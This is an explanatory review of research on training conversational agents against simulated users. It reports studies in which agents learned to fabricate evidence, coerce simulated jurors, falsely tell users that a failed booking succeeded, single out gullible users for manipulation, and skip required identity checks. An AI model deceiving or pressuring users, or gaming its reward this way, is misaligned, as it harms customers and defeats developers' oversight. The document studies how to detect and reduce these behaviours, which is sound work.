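If simulated users misjudge answers, paying the agent for their approval ought to do damage. One experiment found none. Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant against a 4-billion-parameter simulated user, which privately rated each answer from 1 to 5. They used either these ratings or a larger outside judge's ratings as the reward. They then counted how many items on task-specific checklists the assistant satisfied, out of 10 to 12 for each of 1,024 tasks:

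| Simulated user | Outside judge's rating as reward | User's own rating as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned to give ratings | 41.1% | 41.4% |

The untrained assistant satisfied 28.8%. On a separate set of document-writing conversations, the prompted user's ratings had a correlation of only 0.073 with people's ratings. Training on the prompted user's ratings still worked about as well as training on the judge's.

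However, this set-up gave the agent little opportunity to exploit its user. Conversations lasted only three turns, the user had no price limit or other constraint to give up, and the assistant started out so weak that generally better answers would raise any rating. The result is weaker evidence about long negotiations in which the user may accept a wrong offer.

A safer design keeps the checked outcome as the main reward and adds the user's reactions as a smaller one. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained agents this way on τ-bench tasks. Their simulated user privately labels each of its own messages. Confirming a proposal, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1, and challenging a proposal, asking for clarification or changing its mind counts as −1. For each turn, the algorithm compares these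 scores across attempts at the same task and adds the result to the usual advantage:

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{\text{reaction}}$$

Zhao and colleagues stress that reactions are "not correctness labels" and cap $\lambda$ at 0.5. Adding the reactions to outcome-only training raised average success across nine test domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The gain disappeared when they randomized the signs of the reactions, so the reactions carried useful information. Some retail scores fell, in one case from 52.2% to 43.8%.

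The cap limits the damage from a user that accepts wrong answers. In the headphones task, suppose three of eight attempts end in the correct refund and five in a wrong exchange, and that at some turn the shopper confirms all five wrong exchanges and questions all three refunds. The outcome advantages are +1.29 for the refunds and −0.77 for the exchanges, and the reaction advantages have the same sizes with opposite signs. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the refunds keep an advantage of +0.65 and the exchanges −0.39, so training still favours the refunds, but half as strongly.

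The cap doesn't help when all eight attempts fail, because the outcome advantages are all zero and only the user's reactions distinguish the attempts. If the shopper accepts the wrong headphones in four attempts and objects in the other four, the accepted attempts get an advantage of +0.5 at that turn and the others get −0.5. On tasks the agent can't yet solve, training therefore rewards it for mistakes the user didn't notice.

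## Does a user who gives in teach agents to insist and persuade?

An agent can learn to be pushy from a lenient simulated user if the user gives way under pressure, training reinforces that pressure, and the agent presses more as a result. The evidence for these steps comes mostly from separate experiments. "Pushy" can also mean three different things.

Suppose the headphones shopper has refused the $110 pair. If the agent asks again, or remarks that it's only ten dollars more, it is insisting, because it adds pressure but no new reason. If it mentions a real two-year guarantee, it is persuading with a true reason, and a shopper who then buys hasn't yielded in the sense used here. If it invents the guarantee, or falsely claims that the price goes up tonight, it is deceiving. An agreement reward is the same for all three sales, so an agent that sells more after training may have become more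 insistent, more informative or less honest.

### How easily simulated users give in

*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, tests how simulated users cope with an agent that tries to manipulate them. The researchers used 220 conversations, 20 for each of 11 tactics, which GPT-4o wrote and human experts revised. In some, the agent pressures the user by setting a false deadline, calling a price difference negligible, suddenly turning cold, or stalling until the user concedes. In others, it misleads the user with hidden fees, a made-up rule that an extra is compulsory, or a fake expert's endorsement. The researchers also mention the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it.

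Each simulator wrote the user's reply to the manipulative message, and GPT-4o scored it. The score for strategy reflects whether the user spots the trap and turns it around, for example by asking a pointed question or setting a condition. Rounded to whole numbers, the scores were:

| Simulated user | Strategy score |
|---|---|
| CharacterGLM, a role-play model | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B, replying directly | 38 |
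| Xingchen, Alibaba's role-play service | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning before it replies | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 |
| UserLM-R1, 8 billion parameters | 60 |
| UserLM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 75 |

Zhang and colleagues built their own user simulator, UserLM-R1. Before each message, it writes out what the agent is trying to do, which of the user's concerns are at stake and what to do next. It also updates the user's levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation, and it can hang up. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on examples of this reasoning, then trained them with GRPO. One reward checked the format and length of the reasoning. Others scored how well the reply fitted the character, how good the reasoning was, whether the reply followed from the reasoning, and whether the user identified and countered traps.

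Most of the improvement came before any training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 38 when it replied directly, 49 when it reasoned first, and 53 when it followed the researchers' scheme for what to reason about. Fine-tuning raised the score to 57 and reinforcement learning to 60.

The strategy score doesn't measure how often a user gives in, but the researchers' case studies include clear examples of users doing so. In one, a repairer quoted 400 yuan for replacing a screen and presented labour, adhesive and a screen protector as mandatory. Three of the five models accepted. Qwen3-32B added up the items in its reasoning, confirmed the total and agreed to pay. In another, an agent cut a price from 999 to 99 yuan, with two places left and a midnight deadline. Only the larger UserLM-R1 held back. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that the sales tactic was obvious, then took the offer because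 99 yuan was so little to lose.

A person might reason the same way. Zhang and colleagues based their tactics on real frauds, which work on some people, but they didn't test how often people fall for these tactics. A higher score therefore means a firmer simulated user, and perhaps a less realistic one. The training also rewarded the counterattacks that the test scored. When three human evaluators compared whole ordinary conversations, they preferred DeepSeek-R1 slightly more often than the larger UserLM-R1 (48 against 44, with 28 ties), although Zhang and colleagues claim a consistent advantage for their own simulator.

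Zhang and colleagues also trained sales and recruitment agents, some against UserLM-R1 and others against DeepSeek-R1. They report that the agents trained with UserLM-R1 performed better, especially with assertive customers on a budget in sales and cautious, exacting experts in recruitment. They didn't measure whether either group of agents had become pushier.

### Customers who never leave

A simulated user that never loses interest in the conversation can be too easy to pressure, even if it keeps to its price limit. Chen measured this using 2,790 text conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking a match for an adult child. Customers made a verified payment in 793 of the conversations.

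At up to three points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulated customer the real exchange so far and a profile of the customer, and asked for the next message. A separate model then placed the real and simulated messages on a scale of resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The error $D$ is the simulated stage minus the real one, so a positive error means the simulated customer was closer to buying. Chen's main measure is the difference between the average errors for people who never paid and people who did:

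$$\Delta = \bar{D}_{\text{non-buyers}} - \bar{D}_{\text{buyers}}$$

| Simulated customer | Error for non-buyers | Error for buyers | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, given the customer's profile | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, given the customer's profile | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, also told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their messages and considering a purchase in 21.9%. Customers played by the first simulator were resisting in 13.5% and considering a purchase in 40.1%. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Both groups were about to buy in 4.3% of messages, so the simulator overstated how often customers were interested but undecided, not how often they were about to buy.

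Chen concludes that simulators can't represent declining interest in the customers who lose it, and that the extra instruction only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers. The measure $\Delta$ doesn't support this, because even a perfect simulator would have a positive $\Delta$. The simulator doesn't know whether the customer will eventually pay, and a real customer's next message is a clue to that. If, after identical conversations, half the customers reply "tell me more" (stage 2) and later pay, while the other half reply "no need" (stage 0) and never do, a simulator that gave each reply half the time would match the customers exactly. Its average stage would be 1 for both groups, so its error would be +1 for non-buyers and −1 for buyers, and $\Delta$ would be 2.

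The average error over all customers doesn't have this problem. Weighted for the roughly 72% of Chen's conversations that were with non-buyers, the Claude simulator was about 0.31 of a stage too engaged without the extra instruction and about 0.02 with it. So the instruction may have worked better than Chen claims, though a simulator with a small average error can still lose interest at the wrong moments. The simulators without the instruction were too engaged with both groups, which is good evidence of leniency.

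The gap between real and simulated customers also depended on the agent's previous message. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After the agent pushed them to close the deal, 18.9% of real customers resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the shares considering a purchase were almost the same (3.5% and 4.7%). These figures come from Claude without the extra instruction. They don't depend on who eventually paid, so the objection to $\Delta$ doesn't apply to them.

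In the headphones calculation, pressing a stubborn shopper who couldn't leave earned the agent more reward than an immediate refund, because there was no penalty for each push. Chen's simulated customers resemble that shopper, because they were no more willing to buy than real customers but stayed interested. A reward that shrinks with each extra turn would penalize pushing, but for that shopper it would have to shrink by about 8% a turn before an immediate refund earned more.

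Chen did not train an agent, and collected one simulated message at a time instead of running full conversations. The data therefore show that simulated customers resist too little, but not how often they would eventually walk away.

### Training an agent to change a belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained agents directly on how far they changed another model's mind. Their material was 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The agent played the prosecutor, who had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror, and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three exchanges. The reward was

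$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, $\mu_3$ is its final one, and $r_f$ is a score for following the required format. Neutral jurors started at 0.5 and "stubborn" ones at 0.1.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps of GRPO. With stubborn jurors, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller agent and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. A juror who began at 0.1 therefore ended at about 0.96. "Stubborn" describes the jurors' starting beliefs, which were not hard for the agents to change after training.

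A judge model checked each conversation for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers consider 11 of them misaligned, including false information, misrepresenting evidence, threats, and pressing the juror to change its belief. Training increased the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25%. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six with stubborn jurors. The agents also fabricated more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

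The agents became more insistent too. Wei and colleagues' example of coercive language is "I urge you to update your belief", which makes a demand without giving a reason. Across 8,800 conversations, after adjusting for case difficulty and the agent's prompt, false information and coercion were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger changes in belief. Logical argument, an honest tactic, also had a positive association. These are correlations, so they don't establish that any one tactic changed the juror's mind.

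The agents may have believed some of their false claims. The researchers took claims that the agents had invented and asked them whether each was true, given the evidence. As training went on, the agents became worse at recognising the same fabrications, and worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. An agent that can't tell that a claim is false misleads the juror without intending to, and it receives the same reward.

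By the end of training, the agents used false information in 73% of games with a neutral juror and in nearly all games with a stubborn one. This complicates the idea that users who give in easily teach agents to misbehave. The real evidence may not be enough to persuade a juror who starts out doubtful, and if invented evidence still works, the agent has more to gain from using it. As a hypothetical example, an honest case might raise a neutral juror's belief to 0.85 and a fabricated one to 0.90, a difference that could be lost in the random variation between attempts. If the same two cases brought a doubtful juror to 0.45 and 0.85, GRPO would quickly favour the fabrication. A simulated user therefore has to resist false claims in particular, and a low starting belief doesn't ensure that.

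All the jurors were language models, so the experiment shows that training finds whatever persuades a simulated juror. It does not show whether a person would be harder to persuade.

### What reduced the misleading tactics

Telling the agents which strategies were unacceptable had little lasting effect. Before training, a prompt that defined all 42 strategies reduced the use of misaligned ones by 6.2% in the smaller agent and 13.8% in the larger, but training on the belief reward soon reversed the reduction. The agents' written reasoning identified which strategies the prompt prohibited, but their messages still used them.

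Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned some agents beforehand on 614 conversations without misaligned tactics. Examples written by GPT-5.4-mini lowered the initial count of these tactics by 45.1% for the smaller agent and 16.4% for the larger. These agents also reverted during training, but they stayed somewhat better than agents without the examples.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the judge found in a conversation. With a stubborn juror the belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three such tactics cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 steps the results were:

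| Agent | Change in misaligned strategies per game | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, GPT-5.4-mini examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.4-mini examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The agents still became more persuasive, but much less so than with the belief reward alone, which raised the smaller agent's belief shift by about 76%. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced misleading claims. The same judging procedure determined both the penalty and the final count, so part of the improvement could come from agents learning tactics the judge doesn't recognise.

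An extra training objective taught the agents to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. An agent that knows a claim is false still has no reason to leave it out if its reward goes up when the juror believes it.

### Earlier training on users' ratings

Researchers had already found manipulation in agents trained on simulated users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in four kinds of conversation: personal problems, bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the agent to imitate the highest-rated ones and avoid the lowest-rated.

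The original agent had gone through safety training and behaved well nearly all the time, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users rated the agent badly when it admitted the problem, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to discourage the user from booking. It also learned to encourage users to take drugs and to leave out the dangers of risky choices.

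Williams and colleagues then labelled users in the agent's notes as, for example, independent or gullible, and only the gullible ones rated harmful replies highly. When just 2% of users were gullible, the agent learned to manipulate them and still treated the others properly. It scored no differently from the original agent on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The experiment shows that agents can learn to exploit users who reward harmful replies even when such users are rare. It doesn't show that ordinary simulated users reward harmful replies, because the researchers chose settings and prompts in which they would. Adding firmer users to a lenient simulator may not fix it, since an agent that can tell which users give in can press only those. GRPO might make this targeting easier to learn. Replies to a firm user may all get the same reward, so that group produces no update,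 while a group with a yielding user produces a full-sized update however rare such users are. This is an inference, since Williams and colleagues used a different training method.

Their remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training could stop the agent from lying in the booking task, but the agent learned a subtler way to avoid admitting the error. When one user asked about a film festival and worried about reading subtitles, the agent agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. This was harder to detect with the filter than a lie about a booking.

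### Listeners who harden under pressure

Another approach is to build a simulated listener that reacts badly to pressure. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersuArena, a set of 120 test scenarios with listeners who resist for different reasons. Some hold a firm belief, some feel that the request threatens their identity, some dislike being told what to do, and some have two conflicting motives. The listeners are designed to resist directive language more strongly as it continues and to stop responding to an argument after hearing it more than twice.

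A listener can accept, accept on one condition, reject, or end the conversation without deciding. Its prompt tells it to end the conversation if the persuader's last two messages contained nothing new. The listener's behaviour is mostly set by instructions to the model, and no program tracks its trust or annoyance from turn to turn. Listeners still moved away from the persuader's view. The researchers measured a listener's attitude by privately asking it three yes-or-no questions, including whether it had become more open to the proposal. With the untrained agent, 36.1% of turns made the attitude worse, and the share was at least 15% for every agent in the study.

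They then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on the outcome, a judge's score for its strategy, and the changes in the listener's private answers. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of the scenarios, compared with 35.8% for an agent trained without the private answers and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question about the listener's concerns, and it left concrete plans and requests for a decision until later.

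The agent learned to ask before it argued, but the experiment can't separate the resistant listener's influence from that of the agent's prompt or the judge's score. Liu, Shen and colleagues say that the agent learned this pattern with no explicit instruction about the order of conversational moves. However, its prompt tells it to "Diagnose first", and the judge's score rewarded open questions before arguments.

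The reward also does little to discourage the agent from driving a listener away. The agent gets +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if there is no decision and −3 for rejection. It gets the same −1 whether an undecided listener walks out or is still undecided when the turns run out. Pushing an unconvinced listener is therefore a risk only if the listener might reject the request outright. In the headphones example the agent had more to lose, because it missed out on the reward for the refund if the shopper left.

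The reward includes no check on honesty. The analysis of the agent's messages counts figures and precedents as evidence without checking whether they are true, and the descriptions of the test situations average only 58 words, so the agent has few true figures to cite. In one scenario, a hospital manager must persuade a senior doctor to adopt a new sepsis protocol. The accreditation body has already objected to the old one, but the doctor becomes more hostile at any hint of an administrative motive, so an agent that hides the real reason is likely to do better than one that states it.

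A listener's firmness also depends on the model playing it. On the same 60 scenarios, the trained agent won full acceptance in 45% of conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% with Qwen3-14B and 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers haven't tested the agent with people, so nobody knows which of these listeners is the most realistic.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

A shopper pressured into buying headphones may return them a week later, but a reward given at the moment of purchase has already credited the agent. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) added a penalty for changes of mind when they trained an agent to ask simulated users for charitable donations. They report fewer retractions and slightly larger donations. But these results come from models that predict the outcome from the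 text of the conversation, and those models predicted poorly. In real conversations, they explained about 6% of the variation in changes of mind and about 1% of the variation in agreement.

An end-state check avoids the problem because it doesn't score whether the user agreed. In experiments by Wei and colleagues and Williams and colleagues, agents became measurably more misleading or coercive, but they were rewarded for a change of belief or a good rating. The experiments don't show that agents become pushy under an end-state check, which should normally discourage pushiness.

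The exception is a task in which the customer has to back down, such as the one where the airline passenger asks for a forbidden change. An agent that repeats its refusal until the simulated passenger gives up would earn full reward, and so would one that explains the rule and offers an alternative. Training would still favour repetition if it made the passenger give up sooner and some of the longer conversations failed for other reasons, even though the reward never depended on the passenger's agreement.

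## What does an agent learn when the user never objects to broken rules?

An agent can learn to drop any service rule whose violation leaves the final database unchanged, because the simulated user doesn't object and the end-state check still gives full reward. Whether the agent drops the rule depends on the drawbacks of following it, such as extra turns in which the conversation can go wrong.

Simulated customers stay silent about broken rules mainly because the rules are in the agent's prompt and not in theirs. They can't see the agent's tool calls either. Barres and colleagues point out that the user in such benchmarks learns what the agent has done only through the conversation. If the customers' goal is a refund, they also get it sooner when the agent skips a step. Their prompts tell them to pursue their goal and invent nothing, so they have no reason to complain about procedure.

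Even a much better simulator would still be lenient in this way. A simulated shopper that refuses every wrong product and never gives up its price limit still wouldn't know that the agent should have asked for a zip code. Adding the service rules to its prompt would make it check whether the agent follows them, and the agent might come to rely on reminders that real customers won't give.

### Violations that the final database can't show

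In the headphones task, the correct outcome is a refund to the right account after the agent checks the user's identity and gets an explicit yes. The table shows how an end-state check scores six violations. In the first row, the shop refuses returns after 30 days and the headphones arrived 40 days ago.

| What the agent does | Final database | Reward | Would a real shopper object? |
|---|---|---|---|
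| Refunds a pair that is past the deadline | Wrong | 0 | No, the shopper gains from it |
| Sends the refund to the wrong account | Wrong | 0 | Yes, once the money fails to arrive |
| Skips the identity check | Correct | 1 | Rarely |
| Issues the refund before the shopper says yes | Correct | 1 | Perhaps, if the agent mentions it |
| Reads out the address on the account without checking who is asking | Correct | 1 | Perhaps, but an impostor wouldn't |
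| Promises the money tomorrow when refunds take a week | Correct | 1 | Only after tomorrow |

The end-state check penalizes only the violations in the first two rows. τ-bench also checks for required information, but that check would catch the false promise only if the task called for the agent to give the refund date.

GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so a reward of 1 for a careless refund doesn't by itself make the agent careless. But an identity check, like an extra question, gives the conversation one more way to fail. Suppose the agent checks identity in four of eight attempts, and one of those four fails because the shopper mistypes its zip code and the agent gives up. The seven successes each get an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. The four careful attempts now average −0.38 and the four careless ones +0.38, so training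 makes the agent less likely to check identities. This is a prediction from the reward, as none of the studies below trained an agent against a silent user and then counted how often it skipped a step.

### What a real customer would notice

Real customers haven't read the service rules, so a simulated user that objected to every violation would be less realistic than a silent one. But people can notice a breach that contradicts something they know or can see, such as a refund that went through before they agreed to it, or a claim about their own order that they know is false. A faithful simulator should sometimes object to these.

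Some breaches need a separate checker, however realistic the simulated user is. If an impostor is asking for access, the customer whom the identity check protects isn't in the conversation to object. A shopper who gets a forbidden refund has no reason to report it. Rules that require the agent to mention something are also hard to enforce through user objections, because the customer doesn't know what is missing.

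Even trained reviewers miss answers that leave out information the rules require. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that answers questions about a company's referral bonuses. At least three quality assessors reviewed each of 1,025 answers. The researchers audited the cases where a language-model judge disagreed with the assessors and found 40 answers with such omissions that no assessor had flagged. Customers know less than the assessors, so they would presumably miss more.

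### The same agent with two simulated users

A simulated user can affect how often an agent breaks a rule even if the user never comments on the breach. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, using 97 banking tasks from *τ-Knowledge*, an extension of τ-bench in which the agent works from a large collection of bank documents. The agent must log a successful identity verification before it makes any write, meaning a tool call that changes the bank's records. Their unauthorised-write rate is the share of tasks with at least one write before that point.

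Besides the usual database comparison, the benchmark's reward checks whether the agent made the required tool calls, but it ignores their order. A verification logged after the write therefore counts the same as one logged before it.

Lim and colleagues ran the same agents with different models playing the customer. They also tested each agent with and without skill files, which are written instructions on banking procedures, talking to customers and searching the documents. In all these runs, the agent's prompt included the documents it needed.

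| Agent | Simulated user | Unauthorised-write rate | With skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 32.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 15.6% |

With the Qwen agent, changing the simulated customer's model from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut the number of tasks with a violation from about 31 to 10. The skill files had seemed to reduce violations with the GPT-4o-mini customer, but they had no effect with the DeepSeek customer.

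Lim and colleagues suggest that the violation rate depends on how soon the conversation reaches a write and whether the customer volunteers identifying details. They say the weaker simulator "under-drives the verification exchange", so the agent more often reaches a write with the customer still unverified. But they changed only the simulator model. They didn't vary how much the customer volunteered or count how often it did so, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may differ in many other ways. The Haiku agent's violation rate rose with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stronger simulator, so a stronger simulator doesn't always make an agent look more compliant.

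If their explanation is right, early disclosure can hide rule-breaking. A careless agent that forgets to ask for a name, date of birth and phone number still has what it needs for the check if the customer opens with them, but not if the customer mentions only the problem. Lim and colleagues treat the 32.0% as an artefact of a weak simulator, but they didn't test the agents with people, so the rate with real customers could be closer to either figure.

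The Haiku results also show that better compliance can come with lower reward. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer, the skill files cut the unauthorised-write rate from 41.7% to 15.6%, but task success fell from 25.0% to 15.6%. A training reward based on task success would have favoured the agent without the files, which broke the rule more often. The skill files change more than identity checks, so the checks may not have caused the drop in success. When the agents had to search for documents themselves, the files reduced violations without lowering success.

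### Blocking the write

Lim and colleagues also tried enforcing the rule in code, using a program that blocks any database write attempted before a successful verification and returns a request to verify. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, none of 467 writes came before verification. Task success was 49.0% with the block and 46.2% without it, a difference within the noise. The cost per task rose from about 0.9 cents to 2.2 cents, partly because some conversations became longer.

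The zero violation rate follows from the design, and this agent had broken the rule in only 4.3% of tasks to begin with. A more informative comparison is the researchers' other attempt, a program that divided the conversation into phases, such as verification and execution, and sent the agent back if it reached execution without verification. The agent still broke the rule in 4.4% of tasks, and task success fell to 20.0%. The program sometimes misjudged the conversation's phase and allowed writes from the wrong phase.

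The successful block enforces one rule about the order of two tool calls. It can't check whether the customer agreed to the change or whether what the agent told them was true. Lim and colleagues didn't train any agents with it, but in training it should give the agent a reason to verify, since an agent that never verifies can't change the database and fails every task that needs a change. An agent could also learn to attempt the write first and verify only after a refusal, which is harmless while the block is in place but would do a lot of harm in a system without one.

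### Compiling the rules into the database

LOGIGEN, Baidu's system for generating training tasks, adds a penalty that addresses this habit. Zeng and colleagues have a language model write business rules, design matching database tables, and translate the rules into triggers. These are small programs that the database runs whenever someone tries to add or change a record. If a change breaks a rule, the trigger rejects it and the agent receives an error that includes the broken rule and a hint. The tool descriptions also list these rules, so the agent can know them in advance.

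A rejected change leaves the database as it was. An agent that tries a forbidden exchange, gets an error and then issues the correct refund therefore ends in the same state as an agent that knew the rule. To separate the two, Zeng and colleagues score every tool call. Let $d_t$ be the number of database rows that differ from the correct final state after turn $t$, and $d_0$ the number at the start. Progress is

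$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(d_t, d_0)}{d_0 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Progress runs from 0 at the start to 1 when the task is complete. The reward for the turn is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} P_t - P_{t-1} & \text{if the call succeeds} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the database rejects it} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ a positive penalty. In training, each turn gets the usual GRPO advantage of its whole conversation, plus $r_t$ if that is negative. Positive values add nothing.

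Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and all eight attempts at the headphones task end in the correct refund, one of them after a rejected exchange. Every attempt passes the end-state check, so the ordinary advantages are all zero and the agent would learn nothing from them alone. But the turn with the rejected exchange gets −0.2, so the agent learns to avoid that exchange.

The penalty has less effect when successes are rarer. If three of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.29, and a rejected exchange in a successful attempt still gets +1.09. Training therefore still reinforces the forbidden action, only slightly less than the turns around it. Zeng and colleagues write that the penalty makes the model suppress harmful actions even in conversations that succeed, but this holds only if the penalty is larger than the conversation's advantage.

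The triggers don't need a language model to judge each conversation, but they respond only to attempts to add or change records. They don't respond when an agent reads an address to the wrong person or makes a false promise, because neither action changes a record. If the database recorded identity verifications, a trigger could check for them, much like Lim and colleagues' block.

Most of the work is in building the environments. Zeng and colleagues used one model to generate more than 2,000 of them and a second to compare each set of tables and triggers with the written rules and run the code to confirm that it worked. The second model can miss rules that the first mistranslated. Their system also wrote its own rules, with numerical limits and explicit statuses that suit a database, and set many tasks one step short of a limit so that agents would often run into the rules. A company's existing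 handbook is likely to contain more rules that don't translate into code, such as when to show sympathy.

Agents trained this way did well on τ²-bench. The 32-billion-parameter version succeeded in 79.5% of tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. This doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because the agents also learned from example conversations, and the benchmark's score doesn't count violations that leave the database correct. Results were weaker in the airline domain, which has more complicated rules. The 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 54.7% of airline tasks after reinforcement learning, while a version that only imitated 20,000 successful conversations reached 61.5%. For the larger agent, the figures were 64.7% after reinforcement learning and 64.0% after imitation alone.

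### Judging the answer against a rulebook

Rules about what an agent may tell a customer need a checker that reads the conversation. Stoianov and colleagues needed one because their referral agent can only look things up, so it leaves no database changes to check. They trained the agent with GRPO to write the next reply in each of 4,270 logged conversations, without a simulated user.

The basic reward combined precision, the share of the agent's claims that its retrieved evidence supported, with coverage, the share of the verified facts in a human operator's reply that the agent also gave. It rewarded true statements even when the agent shouldn't make them. For example, a tool may show the bonus due to the person who sent an invitation while the agent is talking to the friend who received it. If the agent tells the friend the amount, the statement is accurate but breaks the disclosure rules.

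The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 compare the agent's sampled answers with a rulebook and give each a compliance score $g$ between 0 and 1. The reward became

$$R = R_{\text{basic}} \times (0.4 + 0.6\,g)$$

so an answer that breaks the rules badly keeps 40% of its reward. A separate judge then tested the agent on 500 conversations held back from training. The share of its text answers with an unsupported claim, a contradiction or a broken rule fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. The agent didn't achieve this by refusing to answer, since the share of conversations in which it gave a text answer rose from 70.0% to 79.8%. Replies addressed the customer's need slightly less often (59.1% against 60.2%). The 17.2% covers all three kinds of fault, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from rule-following.

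In the headphones task, the end-state check gives a correct refund the same reward whether or not the agent checked identity. With a gate like this, the refund would earn 1 with an identity check and 0.4 without one. The agent would then earn more on average by checking identity, unless doing so made it fail more than 60% of the time. Banning refunds without an identity check would require a floor of 0, but then a false alarm from the judge would reduce the reward for a good answer to 0.

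Stoianov and colleagues later replaced the single score with ten specific yes-or-no checks, drawn from assessors' comments on 674 answers, and added a penalty for ignoring what the customer wanted. Among the checks, those for forbidden disclosures and violations of mandatory rules carried the largest weights. In a version of the agent that already had a stricter reward for precision, these changes together reduced the share of faulty answers from 12.3% to 8.1% and raised the share of replies that addressed the customer's need from 60.5% to 70.5%.

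This approach can cover disclosures, omissions and false promises, but the judge makes mistakes and costs money. Training ran for 40 steps of 256 conversations with eight attempts each, which produced about 82,000 answers to judge. In the audit of 1,025 answers, the test judge, which also used GPT-5.5, missed 103 substantive errors that human assessors had caught. An agent trained long enough against such a judge could learn which violations the judge misses.

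## How can developers tell that an agent is exploiting its simulated user?

Developers can test the agent with users it didn't meet in training and check how its behaviour changed during training. The training reward isn't enough to detect exploitation, because it rises whether the agent is getting better at its task or only at handling its simulated user.

### The same simulator at two temperatures

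Zeng and colleagues tested for this problem, which they call "user simulator hacking", in their work on LOGIGEN. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent on some of LOGIGEN's generated tasks, without first having it imitate example conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

Temperature controls how predictable a language model's wording is. Setting it to $T$ raises the probability of each possible next word to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1.0 the shopper's next word is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. At 0.1, the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.98. The low-temperature user therefore gives almost the same reply whenever the agent writes the same message.

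The agent trained at temperature 0.1 earned more reward during training, and sooner, than the agent trained at 1.0. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench at successive points in training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, the 0.1 agent's scores stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1, its scores rose and then fell, and in retail they peaked around steps 600 to 700 before dropping sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and ended ahead, despite its lower training reward.

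This is good evidence of overfitting to one simulator. The test tasks came from τ²-bench, not the training set, so the low-temperature agent could handle new tasks as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the agent that did worse when GPT-4.1 played the user.

The experiment reports only reward and success curves, which don't show what the agent had learned to do. Zeng and colleagues mention phrasing that draws extra hints from the simulator only as an example of what could happen. The agent might equally have come to rely on how DeepSeek-V3.2 words an order number or a confirmation, and then misread GPT-4.1's wording.

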